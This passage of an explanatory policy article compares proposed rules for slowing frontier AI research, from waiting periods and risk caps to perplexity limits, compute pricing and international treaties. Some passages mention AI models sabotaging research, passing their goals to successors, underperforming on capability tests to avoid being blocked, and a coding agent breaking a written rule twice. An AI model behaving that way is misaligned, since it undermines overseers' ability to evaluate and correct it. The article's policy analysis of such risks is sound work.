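The earlier estimate for Anthropic's own 14-day wait was based on a developer that trains four new models a year, each of which makes research 19 percent faster. Such a developer would lose about 38 days of research a year with a 60-day wait and about 57 with a 90-day wait. The nine-month lag would keep its researchers three models behind, so research would run at about 60 percent of full speed and the developer would lose nearly five months of research a year.

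The loss of research speed would grow as AI became more useful for research. If each new model doubled research speed, a 90-day wait would halve that speed and a nine-month lag would cut it to an eighth. If models hardly helped, neither rule would slow research much, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have little reason to object. The AI Futures Project says that a lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would usually get a model before the developer's researchers did, which would give outsiders a chance to find its faults.

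To enforce either rule, auditors have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. An exemption for safety work brings back the classification problem that the floors were meant to avoid. A developer might also avoid the wait by improving an old model a little at a time, unless the law defines what makes a model new.

In June, Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he extended this to training, and WPXI quotes him as favouring "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. This would need reliable tests of capability, which he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to run. A developer has a reason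 to make its models do badly on such tests, to avoid being blocked. Auditors could check for this by briefly training the model on the tested skill and seeing whether its score jumps.

### Capping the risk itself

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would be the best rule if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors would get the same access as employees and estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that permanently ends human control.

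A cap on risk would reward any precaution that lowers the risk. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor could withdraw that model and carry on with a safer one. It could also choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, and it would be at no disadvantage if its rivals needed the same precaution to stay under the cap.

However, 1 percent a month is a very high limit. The US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate. A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. Three companies that stayed exactly at 1 percent would together have a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in 18 months and a 59 percent chance in 30. If companies slowed down to stay under the cap, the risk would last longer, so a government would need to lower the cap over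 time or limit the total risk.

The estimates are also easy to influence. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. An official who disliked a company could use the assessments to punish it. Floors are harder to abuse because they set the same minimum for every company and make exceptions easy to spot. A monthly cap also gives companies little reason to fund research that will take several years to produce results.

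### Pachocki's shared limit

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki asked developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm:

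$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, OpenAI's reported score of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. A later model with a score of about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce important results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more major new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

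Perplexity has a practical advantage over a list of dangerous skills because a developer can measure it during pretraining and stop before it crosses the limit. Measuring it also doesn't require testers to guess which skills will appear.

But perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The improvement came mostly from later training and from reasoning, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki himself lists this weakness.

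Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into tokens in its own way and tests on different data. Pachocki reported results on OpenAI's internal code, which no competitor can use. An auditor would need a shared text that none of the developers had trained on.

Pachocki's proposal also does not yet set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He did not say who would verify the milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A rival that refused to join would lose nothing and could overtake the developers that stopped.

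The Institute for Progress paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the government give companies incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers or into safety if automated research crosses a threshold that signals severe risk. Companies would give up nothing until then, so the rule would be easier to accept now, but someone would still have to set the threshold in time.

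### Changing the price of compute

A government or a cloud company could also influence developers through prices, without checking what they use their chips for. Jensen and colleagues studied this with the model that defined the size of the safety tax, θ. In that model, performance rises with the compute spent on it, *X*ₚ, to the power β. Putting this into the formula for safety gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\,X_s^{\alpha}\,X_p^{-\theta\beta}$$

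where *X*ₛ is safety compute and *B* is efficiency at producing performance. Safety *s* is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90 percent chance of no disaster.

If compute becomes more expensive and a developer halves what it buys for both safety research and building its model, *s* changes by a factor of 2 to the power (θβ − α). The developer does less safety research, but its model is also weaker and easier to make safe. Safety improves only if the second effect is larger, meaning θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both one half and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of no disaster. If θ is 2, halving its compute raises that chance to 92.7 percent. If θ is one half, the chance drops to 88.3 percent. Nobody has measured θ, so we don't know whether a tax on compute would make frontier AI safer or more dangerous.

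Making compute cheaper only for the careful developer seems sensible. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy puts this developer so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and that the developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, so does the chance of a disaster, provided the prize for winning is fixed. This may not hold if the developer also gains from better performance itself.

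A smaller subsidy to the careful developer can backfire, because the careless one cuts safety to keep up. If either can cause a disaster, the careful developer's extra safety may not make up for this loss. Subsidising the careless developer can work better, because it relieves the pressure on the one most likely to cut safety, while the careful one gives up little safety to compete. In one of the paper's examples, the careful developer considers a disaster twice as bad as its rival does, and a subsidy halves one developer's compute price. Subsidising the careless developer is safer at every value of θ shown. In another example, where safety is much easier to produce and performance is harder, subsidising the careful developer is better when θ is high.

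Jensen and colleagues also define carefulness as believing that safety is hard to achieve. Under this definition, a subsidy for the careful developer is reliably better than one for its rival only when the two developers' beliefs are very far apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. They did not prove these results but solved the model for many sets of numbers, and each developer in it chooses only once. Still, a government should not assume that money for the more careful company makes everyone safer.

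A price is harder to refuse than a pledge, but a developer that owns its chips or rents them abroad could avoid it.

### Publishing capability findings at once

Companies race partly because a discovery gives them a head start. In his paper on the contest for first place, Gan asks what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. He calls this open source, by which he means sharing research results, not just the weights of a finished model.

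All developers would then work from one shared frontier. A developer that worked harder would bring everyone's next model forward equally, so it would gain no advantage in the contest for the prize. In a race, a developer gets the full benefit of arriving earlier, but its own system adds only a third of the total hazard. With a shared frontier, its research brings forward its arrival and the total hazard in the same proportion. In the model, developers then choose the same slow pace as under the best common rule with no limit on delay.

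Gan lists three ways real publication would fall short of this. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start, and by his numbers a three-month head start would improve its odds against each rival by 25 percent. Research that stays private brings back the race. Foreign rivals can read what American companies publish without having to publish anything themselves.

The model may also overstate the benefit of publication, because it averages the developers' research instead of adding it up. If sharing kept them from repeating one another's experiments, capability would advance faster for the same compute. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an auditor can easily check that a company has published a paper but would have to search its internal research to find out what it held back.

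### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their own models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. At each company, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor will evaluate it, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the results.

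The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies work. It is voluntary and has no penalties, so a company that breaks its promise or withdraws risks only its reputation. It also doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so neither rivals nor customers can be sure of learning about a failure.

The audits could still help if they made safety research more effective. In Gan's model, making that research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if nobody sped up. But racing developers would use part of the gain to speed up, as they do when the safety share rises, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

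The accord may be more useful as a place to negotiate a limit on speed. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Altman has said that these could include shared limits based on perplexity. Such meetings carry legal risk because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research and standards work case by case, and he would treat agreements on research speed separately from agreements on prices or output. An agreement to slow research would still delay better products, so companies would want legal protection before signing.

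### A rival abroad

The accord does not bind any Chinese developer. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. These could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but they don't limit training, so a developer can't count on them when it decides how much time it can lose.

A treaty could do much more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the US and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available. They make verification central because the two sides don't trust each other. The AI Futures Project estimates that a slowdown in the US alone could gain a year or so, while an international one could gain years or even decades.

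An agreement between countries is harder to verify than one between a few companies. A state can hide data centres, tamper with equipment and refuse the other side's auditors. Governments may need to attach devices to the hardware to confirm that chips only run models and don't train them. Without this preparation, the AI Futures Project says, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other. During a long agreement, countries also accumulate chips that they aren't allowed to use for capability research. If the agreement collapsed, both sides could race much faster than before.

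Opponents of slowing down say that the US would lose its lead before any treaty existed. Amodei makes the same argument against a full pause, although he supports a slower pace. He says the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions, and wants Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to help hold China back. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause by every country. Amodei's answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

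The AI Futures Project answers that the US could speed up again if China came close to taking over. This works only if officials notice in time, and leads are hard to measure. Research that has slowed for a year also can't return to full speed immediately. The answer is more convincing if the slowdown also makes the lead harder to steal.

### Who gains, and who checks

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the rules would protect companies that can afford "armies of lawyers". He argues that those companies would help write the rules, and that the regulator could abuse its power to stop models. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials.

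How far this is true depends on the rule. Equal compute shares keep developers in the same order, but they could hurt a newcomer with too few customers to fill 70 percent of its chips, which would have to leave some idle. A common capability limit lets others catch up, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait. A waiting period most slows developers whose models already speed up their research, probably the companies at the front. Anthropic would therefore have trouble using its own proposal to shut out smaller rivals, though it could gain if the wait held back a competitor with a stronger model. The power to block a model is the easiest to abuse, because officials would use it against one company at a time.

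Weak verification is a problem for all of these rules. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports would bind a company that wanted to cheat. Anthropic has written one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own use. He also reports that developers have not fully kept their promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

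Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait, since the company itself decides which work counts as safety and so is exempt. Its writer, who uses coding agents every day, trusts only rules that software enforces because one agent broke a written rule twice. A law could apply the same principle to people by requiring a new model's weights to stay for 90 days on servers that capability researchers cannot reach. An auditor could then check the access records instead of judging the purpose of each experiment. The auditor would also need to know where all the copies of the weights were, since a company could copy them elsewhere.
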